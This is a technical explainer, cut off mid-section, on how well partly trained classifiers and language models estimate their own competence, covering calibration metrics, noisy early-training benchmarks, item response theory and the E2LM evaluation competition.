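# How well AI systems can judge their own competence before training is finished

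## What does it mean for an unfinished system to judge its own competence?

A machine learning system assesses its own competence when it estimates how likely it is to succeed at a task. Competence is the probability that the system succeeds in its current state, and confidence is the probability of success that the system, or an estimator attached to it, assigns. Researchers have studied confidence mostly in finished models. But image classifiers, language models and learning agents all acquire their abilities gradually, and engineers can stop, copy, test or use them at any point during training. An engineer deciding whether a half-trained model is good enough for a job needs an estimate before training ends. A learning agent that picks its own exercises needs one too, and its estimate has to stay accurate as training continues.

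### Training, and the ways it can be incomplete

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A training program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. Each round of adjustments is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A complete run can occupy a computing cluster for months, according to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating hardware faults in such runs.

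A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment of training. To resume a run, engineers also need the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the seeds of the random number generators, according to *MoFa* (2025). They need only the weights to ask the model questions, so even a checkpoint from the first week of training can answer, though its answers will be worse.

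Training can be unfinished because the run is still going or because it was interrupted. *MoFa* recounts that when Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and attributes 78% of the interruptions in a run on about 32,000 GPUs to hardware. Most of these interruptions erase only the work done since the last checkpoint.

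The most interesting unfinished systems are those between training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence of stages for an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models are first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then taught to handle long documents in a shorter stage. The result is a base model, which predicts text and has had no dedicated training to follow instructions. Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when a checker accepts the result. Training the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days, about 47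 of them before post-training.

Each training stage starts from the weights left by the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later stages of the earlier OLMo 2 model, loading the last pretraining checkpoint for midtraining, the last midtraining checkpoint for fine-tuning, and so on, with new checkpoints every 200 to 1,000 updates. The final checkpoint from one team is therefore the starting point for the next. When training ends is also partly the developers' choice. After completing Olmo 3, its developers ran the reinforcement learning for longer, got a better model, and released it as Olmo 3.1. Below, "partly trained" therefore means that more training is planned, whatever the model can already do.

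### This answer, this kind of task, or the future

"How good is it?" can mean several things, and an estimate that answers one of them well may be useless for another.

A system can judge a particular answer it has given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had language models propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that this answer is correct. They contrast this with P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged before it has produced any answer. They found the true value of P(IK) by sampling many answers to the same question and calculating the fraction that were right. If 12 answers out of 30 are right, the model's competence on that question is 0.4. One of those 12 answers may still deserve a P(True) close to 1, because its correctness may be easy to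 see once it is written.

Averaged over many questions, P(IK) becomes a success rate for a kind of task, which is what an engineer usually wants to know about a checkpoint. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, apply the idea to software agents as P(IS), "I succeed". They ask for the probability before the agent starts work on a bug, at several points during the work, and after it has produced a patch. The first estimate is about the task, while the last is about the particular patch. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also distinguish confidence before an attempt from confidence after it. The weights stay fixed in both studies, so any change in confidence comes from what the model has seen of the task, not from training.

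For a classifier that always gives the same output for the same image, competence on one image is either 0 or 1, and a confidence of 0.7 expresses ignorance about which. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, give a definition that also covers tasks where an answer can be nearly right:

competence at x = P( error on x < δ | x, the model )

The user chooses both the measure of error and the tolerance δ. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the formula reduces to ordinary confidence.

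The last thing a system can judge is its future competence, or how good it will be after more training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of forecast by asking language models to predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. A model that now fails four arithmetic problems in five may fail almost none next month. Whether it can improve depends on how much of its uncertainty is epistemic (more data or training would remove it) and how much is aleatoric (the outcome itself varies). Low confidence in its present answer can come from either kind.

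### Where the confidence comes from

The cheapest source is the network's own output. A classifier produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to 1:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the highest serves as its confidence in the predicted class. This confidence is available with every prediction, without extra computation, from the first step of training. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens in the same way, so different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", split the probability between them. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, address this by searching for the model's ten most probable answers, grouping those that mean the same, and adding up their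 probabilities.

A second source is an estimator that researchers train separately and attach to the model. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output unit to a language model and trained it to predict P(IK). Rajendran and LeVine's estimator, ALICE, reads a classifier's internal activations. It first estimates whether the input resembles the training data. It then fits a small, well-calibrated classifier to the activations to estimate the probability of each label, and adds up the probabilities of the labels for which the main network's error would stay within δ.

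The paper on ALICE, a competence estimator, is unusual in testing it on deliberately undertrained models. A tiny network trained on handwritten digits for a single iteration was right 12% of the time. Its softmax confidence was a very poor guide to which inputs it was competent on, with a mean average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) of 0.05, while ALICE scored 0.999. The gap was much smaller for a much larger image network stopped after one epoch at 9% accuracy, where ALICE scored 0.913 and softmax 0.899. An unfinished model's softmax confidence can therefore be a very poor guide to its competence or a decent one, and low accuracy alone does not show which.

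The third source is the confidence the system states when prompted for a probability, such as "80%". This requires a model that can follow instructions, so it becomes available late in training. Wang and colleagues did not use it for pretraining checkpoints because early trials went badly. Instead, they fine-tuned the checkpoints to state their confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. That digit comes from a trained estimator, much as it would with an attached unit, so the model's own report is harder to distinguish from an add-on.

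### Scoring confidence against results

Whatever its source, confidence has to face a record of successes and failures. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P( answer correct | confidence = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

so that of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite test can check this for every possible p. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a dramatic gap may rest on a handful of cases.

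Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. Take 100 answers. Sixty carry confidence 0.9, and 45 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. The other forty carry confidence 0.6, and 24 are right, which is exactly 0.6 and leaves no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Binning is a choice, though. Guo and colleagues cut the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Wang and colleagues replace bins with a smoothing method. ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

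Discrimination is a separate property: whether successes receive higher confidence than failures, whatever the absolute level. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

AUC = (W + T/2) / (R × F)

Here R is the number of right answers, F the number of wrong ones, W the number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and T the number of tied pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example there are 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them and ties in 1,059, so the AUC is about 0.58, only a little better than chance.

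The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, with the outcome y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Some researchers prefer this score as a single summary because it rewards both calibration and discrimination. To tell which of the two has changed, they have to split the score into calibration and refinement. The score for the 100 answers is 0.222.

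Suppose someone relabels the answers marked 0.9 as 0.75, because only 75% of them are right. The ECE falls to zero, but the AUC stays the same because the order of the answers has not changed. A model that is right 20% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.2 also has an ECE of zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Its AUC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers all get the same confidence.

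| Confidence judgments | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers at 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
| Same answers, with 0.9 relabelled 0.75 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |
| Right 20% of the time, confidence always 20% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |

The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, since someone who knew only the model's overall score could do as well.

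Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex to review patches that the same model had written for 100 software tasks. On average, it gave the patches a 73% chance of success, but only 35% succeeded, and the ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits two numbers to shift and stretch the confidence scale, reduced the ECE to 0.01. The review's AUC was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, so it may have been no better than chance. The correction supplied the missing base rate but did not make the model any better at telling which patches would fail.

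Barkan and colleagues found the reverse when they had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chances on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, yet most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. This failing is preferable for someone with a few graded results, who can easily use them to correct estimates that are too high overall but not to fill in missing information about individual answers.

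The Brier scores in the last column of the table can mislead anyone comparing checkpoints. The model that cannot discriminate has the best score of the three. If a model's confidence always equals its overall success rate a, its Brier score is a × (1 − a), which is 0.16 at 20% accuracy, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. As such a model trained from 20% to 90%, its score would get worse and then better, even though its confidence never separated right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists faced a related problem when comparing people of different skill. Their usual remedy, described in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), is a ratio called meta-d′/d′. It divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well the person or model performs the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information that went into the answers. The measure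 works best with fixed answer options and is harder to apply to open-ended text.

Even good discrimination need not come from self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues concede that an estimator trained to predict P(IK) may learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether this model can answer it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found the same ambiguity in models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. Models shown the exact test items predicted their own rates with an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". A general sense of difficulty can be useful enough in a finished model, but the distinction matters a good deal during training, because a question's general difficulty stays the same while the model learns the answer.

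### When the target and the judge both move

Competence can change substantially between neighbouring training stages. *How2Everything* (2026) scores models on writing how-to instructions. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 0.06 after 20,000 steps and 1.59 at the end of pretraining, nearly 1.9 million steps later. It then scored 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after post-training. An accurate estimate from the end of pretraining would have been too low by a factor of four after midtraining.

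Averaging over training can hide such errors. Wang and colleagues describe an estimator that always outputs 60% for two checkpoints, one of which is right 50% of the time and the other 70%. The ECE over the checkpoints' pooled answers is zero, even though the estimate is 0.1 too high for the weaker checkpoint and 0.1 too low for the stronger one.

Training changes both a model's competence and its means of judging that competence. Output probabilities come from the same weights as the answers, so a training step that changes the answers can also change the confidence, and nothing guarantees that the two changes match. The confidence a model states in words has the same weakness. Training a model to predict its own behaviour does not remove the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on records of its own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, and the tuned model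 partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

Freezing an attached estimator solves half of the problem but makes the other half worse. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is trained on the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" between two checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, the model gets the question about France's capital wrong, and two different estimators would both be correct to give it low confidence. One detects some sign inside the model that the fact is missing, while the other has only learned that the model fails this question. No calibration test on the earlier checkpoint can distinguish them, but at the later one only the first will raise its confidence. Refitting the estimator at every checkpoint would avoid this difficulty, but it requires a fresh set of graded answers each time, and anyone who has those has already measured the model's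 competence from outside.

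## How is the competence of a partly trained model measured?

Researchers usually measure a model's competence by giving it questions and grading the answers. This mostly works for finished models, but it often fails early in training, because on many standard benchmarks a checkpoint that has learned something scores about the same as one that has learned nothing. Researchers can't check a model's confidence more precisely than they can measure its success rate, so a poor benchmark also makes any study of self-assessment unreliable.

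### Scores at the floor

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used test of academic knowledge, has four options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. A checkpoint that has learned the answers to 2% of the questions and guesses the rest has an expected score of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25, or 26.5%. On a sample of 1,000 questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The checkpoint's knowledge adds only 1.5 points to its expected score, so its result on a single test can easily be indistinguishable from guessing.

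The full MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which reduces chance variation to 0.4 points, but small models' scores on it are still noisy. In *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025) tracked models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights over their first 200 billion training tokens. The MMLU scores fluctuated, and larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones. Only one of the two 3-billion-weight designs clearly moved ahead, at around 180 billion tokens.

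When a model has to write out its answer, guessing gives a score of about zero, instead of the 25% expected on questions with four options. A checkpoint that solves none of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K benchmark may be close to solving them or nowhere near, and accuracy doesn't show which because it gives no partial credit. On multiple-choice questions too, the probability of the right option can rise from 5% to 24% without changing the score, as long as some wrong option is more probable.

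Chance-level accuracy also makes self-assessment look better than it is. A checkpoint that guesses on four-option questions can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 25%. But its confidence cannot rank its answers better than chance, because its guesses are right only by luck.

### The format of the question

Much of the trouble with MMLU comes from its format. In the usual version, the prompt lists four options with letters, and the evaluator checks whether the model gives the highest probability to the right letter. In the cloze version, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answer texts as continuations, such as "Venus" and "Mercury". The cloze version is much closer to what pretraining teaches.

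Yagoubi and colleagues ran both versions on the same checkpoints. On the cloze version (MMLU-var), scores differed by model size from early in training, and even two designs of the same size scored differently. The checkpoints had evidently learned some science before they could choose between lettered options, a skill that usually appears later, after perhaps a trillion tokens. Competence is therefore specific to both the task and its format. A checkpoint can be right to have low confidence in its choice of letter even when the fact is already in its weights.

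The choice of evaluation set-up can largely reverse a ranking of models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, October 2026) compared set-ups on 11 checkpoints from each of 26 models. Each model had 2 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. One comparison ranked six Norwegian models, which differed only in their training text, under two set-ups. The first used the cloze format and measured accuracy. The second used lettered options, measured the probability of the right answer, and combined the tasks differently. The two rankings disagreed about the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.6 (the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs). The text collection that looked best under one set-up looked worst under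 the other.

To decide which choices were better, Qian and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in a single choice. They used three criteria: whether scores rise as training goes on, how far the best model scores above chance relative to the noise, and whether the ranking of models holds from one checkpoint to the next.

| Choice | Win rate, 2-billion models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
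| Probability of the right answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered options | 20% | 38% |

Putting five solved examples in the prompt also beat giving none, in 70% of comparisons for the small models, and using several differently worded prompts beat using one. The larger models in the right-hand column had 7 to 9 billion weights and far more training. There were only three of them, so the shift towards accuracy and lettered options is only suggestive, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The best format early in a run may therefore not be the best one later, and switching formats halfway will cause a jump in the curve that has nothing to do with learning. Running both formats from the start avoids this.

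These criteria favor tests that give a clean signal, but a narrow or irrelevant test can give one too. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for which set-up is best.

### Signal, noise and averaging over checkpoints

Even with a sensible format, scores move between neighbouring checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. Whether this matters depends on how far apart the models are that someone wants to compare. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turn this into two quantities for each benchmark:

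signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last n checkpoints / mean of those scores

The signal comes from the final checkpoints of models trained with similar amounts of computation. When several models have a noise figure, the researchers average the figures. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

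In an invented example, models A and B finish at 40 and 44 on each of two benchmarks, so the signal on both is 4/42, or 0.095. On the steadier benchmark, each model's last five scores have a standard deviation of 1. The noise is 1/40 for A and 1/44 for B, which average 0.024, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 4.0. On the jumpier benchmark, the standard deviation is 3 and the ratio is 1.3.

| Benchmark | Last five scores of A | Last five scores of B | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
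|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 39, 41, 39, 41, 40 | 43, 45, 43, 45, 44 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 4.0 |
| Jumpy | 37, 43, 37, 43, 40 | 41, 47, 41, 47, 44 | 0.095 | 0.072 | 1.3 |

On the benchmark with steady scores, B beats A for every pair of checkpoints. On the one with fluctuating scores, A beats B in 4 of the 25 possible pairs, but averaging the five scores for each correctly ranks B ahead.

Measuring noise across the last checkpoints of a single run takes little compute, but noise also comes from the random initial weights and the order of the training data. To test whether noise between checkpoints is a fair substitute for noise between reruns, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion weights each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between reruns (R² of 0.82 for initial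 weights and 0.86 for data order).

The main dataset covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models, from 60 million to 32 billion weights. It includes models trained on 25 different text collections, so it can be used to test whether the collection that gives the better small model also gives the better large one, a judgment developers often have to make. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with the share of these judgments that were correct (R = 0.79). Neither signal nor noise alone was a very useful predictor. Noise in a 13-billion-weight model's scores also correlated with the error in predicting those scores from smaller models (R = 0.65).

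The researchers then tried three ways of raising the ratio, one of which was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping just 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects improved the share of correct decisions by 2.6 points, and keeping 6 subjects of AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark, improved it by 5. They suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of badly made questions, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven would be expected by chance, so ten is weak evidence.

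Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints was a simpler remedy. It raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks, and reduced the error in predicting a large model's score on 20 of the 30. When the researchers compared models partway through training, a moving average of the scores also matched the final ranking more often than a single checkpoint did, at almost every point in the run.

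The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower bits per byte is better, and this measure can improve long before the model gets anything right. Switching to it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, models with 150 million weights had ranked pairs of text collections in the same order as billion-weight models 51% of the time, no better than chance. With bits per byte, the rankings agreed 90% of the time. On SQuAD, a reading test, however, the switch increased the error in predicting the 13-billion-weight model's score from 7.6% to 27.8%.

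Another drawback of bits per byte, the smoothest measure of progress, is that it cannot replace accuracy in studies of self-assessment. It is computed from the same output probabilities that serve as the model's confidence, so using it to check that confidence would mean checking the probabilities against themselves. Measuring calibration requires a record of right and wrong answers, even if that record is noisy.

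A single checkpoint can give a badly misleading measure of a model's grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) examined a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had reported that this warm-up teaches something about grammar. The study used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, and a model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers compared models with and without the warm-up at three sizes and on four mixtures of training text, averaging scores over six checkpoints from the second half of each run. The warm-up models scored higher on BLiMP in 9 of the 12 comparisons, but only one of these gains exceeded its own standard deviation across checkpoints. On the average of ten general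 benchmarks, the gain exceeded its standard deviation in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

In longer runs, the grammar differences varied widely between checkpoints. With 3 billion weights and web text alone, the warm-up model was ahead by 3.1 points after 42 billion tokens and behind by 15.5 after 100 billion. On another mixture, it was 10.3 points behind at 42 billion tokens and 1.3 ahead at 84 billion. Someone who tested only one checkpoint from either run could have confidently concluded that the warm-up helped or that it hurt, depending on the checkpoint. Averaging over checkpoints helps only partly, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training and most of these configurations had only one run.

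Averaging scores across checkpoints also changes what the score describes. When the questions and procedure are fixed, a dip at one checkpoint means that those weights answer fewer of the questions correctly. The average of five checkpoints is a better guide to how far the run has progressed, but a checkpoint's confidence should be judged against its own answers. A researcher who compares that confidence with the average score may attribute to the model a gap that the averaging created.

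### Questions that suit the checkpoint's level

A fixed set of questions is wasteful as well as noisy. Early in training most of the questions are too hard to be informative, and by the end many are too easy. Exam designers solved a similar problem with item response theory, which places test takers and questions on one scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its two-parameter version to checkpoints:

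P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. The discrimination of confidence scores is a different quantity. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The researchers estimated a and b for every question from the graded answers of 102 existing models on a public leaderboard. They could then hold those values fixed and estimate a new checkpoint's θ, the ability that best explains its pattern of right and wrong answers. Right answers count for more on questions where a is high.

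The formula also shows which question to put next. How much a question contributes to the precision of the estimate is its Fisher information:

information = a² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct))

A question gives the most information about a checkpoint's ability when the checkpoint has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Take a question with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0. For a checkpoint with ability θ = 0, the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. For a weak checkpoint with θ = −3, the chance of success is about 0.25%, and the information is about 0.01. The weak checkpoint would have to answer about a hundred such questions to give as much information as one well-matched question.

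Every test session starts with the same question. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability, θ, and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level, so the next question is easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one. The test stops after a set number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a set of everyday scenes with four possible continuations, one 7-billion-parameter model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway.

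Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six pretraining runs of models with 2.8 to 65 billion weights, using six benchmarks and 61 to 94 checkpoints from each run. They compared it with two simpler procedures, which used randomly chosen questions either to measure accuracy or to estimate ability. The averages below are for 100 questions per benchmark.

| Method | Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | Total movement of the curve relative to net change | Correlation of score with training progress |
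|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Random questions, ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Matched questions, ability | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement in predicting another benchmark came from the ability scale, and most of the reduction in jumpiness came from matching the questions. A curve that only rises would score about 1 in the middle column, so even the best method produced a curve that still moved up and down a good deal. Matched questions also helped at the top of the scale. During the last 30% of training of the 7-billion OLMo 2 model, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed flat while estimated ability kept rising. Matching also selected fewer mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a matched set.

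The method is useful for studying self-assessment because, once θ is known, the formula gives a chance of success on every question in the benchmark, including those the checkpoint has never answered. A researcher could compare these estimates with the model's own confidence, question by question. However, the estimates are only as good as the assumptions behind them. The formula represents all of a model's ability on a benchmark with one number. Difficulties come from other models, and a question that is hard for them may not be hard for a checkpoint with a different training history. The two-parameter formula also allows the chance of success to fall to zero, although random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so it fits worst for models that score near chance. The method cannot distinguish the difficulty of questions that none of the 102 models solved, and Hofmann and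 colleagues recommend refitting the values as better models appear. Probes that estimate benchmark scores from a checkpoint's activations could save even more computation, but researchers must first fit them to real scores.

### A competition to build better early tests

The E2LM competition (Early Training Evaluation of Language Models), held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, asked entrants to design tests of scientific knowledge for models early in training. It ran from July to December 2025 and offered a first prize of $6,000, according to *From Noise to Knowledge* (E2LM Competition, 2025). Entrants received checkpoints of models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights, covering training up to 200 billion tokens. The organisers withheld later checkpoints, up to a trillion tokens, so that entrants could not tailor their tests to them.

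The score was a weighted sum:

score = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance

Signal quality measures how steadily and smoothly scores rise during training. For ranking consistency, the organisers took two designs of the same size, noted which was ahead on average between 100 and 200 billion tokens, and counted how often it was still ahead at later checkpoints. Scientific compliance is the average lead of a model trained on science-heavy text over one trained only on web text. Compliance matters because a test can easily produce smooth curves without measuring scientific knowledge. HellaSwag scored 0.99 for signal quality and 0.94 for ranking consistency, but zero for compliance, because both models did equally well on it. Its total was 59.0%, compared with 71.7% for MMLU-var, the baseline that entrants had to beat.

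*NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective by the organisers at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the winners, reports that 128 teams registered but only 12 submitted a valid entry. The three winning teams all started from existing questions. Team Morai replaced accuracy with the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of the wrong ones. *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge*, an abstract for a winning entry, gives a rationale for this sort of measure: models learn to write fluently very early, so a good test should separate true statements from fluent false ones. Morai's measure alone scored 0.72, almost the same as the baseline. The team then kept only the half of the questions on which the probability of the right answer had risen most between the first and last checkpoints, which raised the score to 0.80.

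Team Noor also filtered questions. It kept those that showed a rising trend and that, in most subjects, a language model had accepted as scientific five times out of five. It measured the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. Team Shaikespear mostly compared datasets, and its best result was 0.76 with an existing collection called SciKnowEval. New questions from university exams did poorly, at 0.35, probably because many relied on notation introduced elsewhere in the exam.

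The entries do not fully support TII's conclusion that measures based on probabilities consistently beat accuracy. When Shaikespear scored questions from MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by the length-adjusted log-probability of the right answer, the total score fell from 0.75 to 0.63, and signal quality fell too. Almost the same measure won 93% of comparisons in the study by Qian and colleagues. The two groups used different models, questions and criteria, and their conflicting results suggest that no measure is best for every purpose. The probability of a right answer can rise because the model has learned the fact or because it has become better at the style of the answer.

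Filtering questions by their learning curves also has a drawback. A test made of questions on which models improved will show improvement, and it leaves out whatever the models failed to learn or forgot. Such a test may be fine for comparing two designs, but it is a biased check on confidence because the success rate on the selected questions will tend to be higher than on the subject as a whole.

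### From a snapshot to the released model

Developers can also test an intermediate snapshot to help predict what the released model could do, such as help with a cyberattack. If a snapshot repeatedly succeeds at a task, it has the ability, and it would be imprudent to assume that further training will remove it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the released model will lack the ability. The test may be too hard to detect partial ability, or it may use a format the snapshot has not learned to handle. Later training may also add the ability, as when the smallest OLMo 2 model's score for how-to instructions quadrupled during midtraining.

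Snapshots are better at predicting which of two models will be ahead than how good either will be. On MMLU-var, the design that led at 200 billion tokens was still ahead at about 84% of the later checkpoints. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an early lead is a useful but far from certain guide, and TII notes that the agreement varied between configurations. Final scores are harder to predict, partly because engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which itself shifts the scores.

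Post-training also complicates measurement, because evaluators usually test a base model with solved examples or cloze questions and a released assistant with plain instructions. If the assistant scores 20 points higher, it may have gained ability, or the format may just suit it better. Testing both models in both formats can separate the two explanations. If the base model does nearly as well as the assistant on cloze questions but far worse with instructions, most of the gain comes from following the instruction format better. Repeating the test on a few neighbouring checkpoints then shows whether the remaining difference is larger than the usual variation between them.

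## Does a classifier's confidence become more or less accurate as training continues?

Engineers usually train an image classifier on the same labelled images for dozens or hundreds of epochs. Its accuracy on new images rises quickly at first and then slowly. Its calibration can improve for a while and then deteriorate, even as its confidence becomes a better guide to which answers are right. The best checkpoint for confidence therefore depends on which of these two properties someone needs.

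### Splitting the loss in two

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network gave the correct class. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper losses, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by giving the true probability. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.75 has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and exaggerating the confidence to 0.9 worsens the expected score to 0.21.

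The average value of a proper loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. For the Brier score, with answers grouped by confidence, the split is

Brier score = Σ share × (confidence − accuracy)² + Σ share × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

where "share" is each group's share of the answers. The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, which is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome for someone who already knows the confidence. It is zero if the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones completely, and largest if they carry no information. Take again the 100 answers of which 60 had confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.75, and 40 had 0.6 for both. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135, the refinement error is 0.2085, and together they make the Brier score of 0.222.

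Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this definition is equivalent to another, in which the refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by relabelling the model's probabilities without retraining it. The calibration error is then the loss that the best relabelling removes. In the example, relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error unchanged.

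### Two different best epochs

Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error on held-out images while training ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Calibration error reached its minimum while refinement error was still falling, and the total loss was lowest at an epoch between the two minima. They had switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to exaggerate the effect, so the minima may well lie closer together in an ordinary run.

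The result matters because engineers often use early stopping: they keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Berta and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by refinement error alone and repairing the calibration afterwards. They estimate refinement error with temperature scaling, a correction with a single adjustable number β:

new probability of class k = pₖ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

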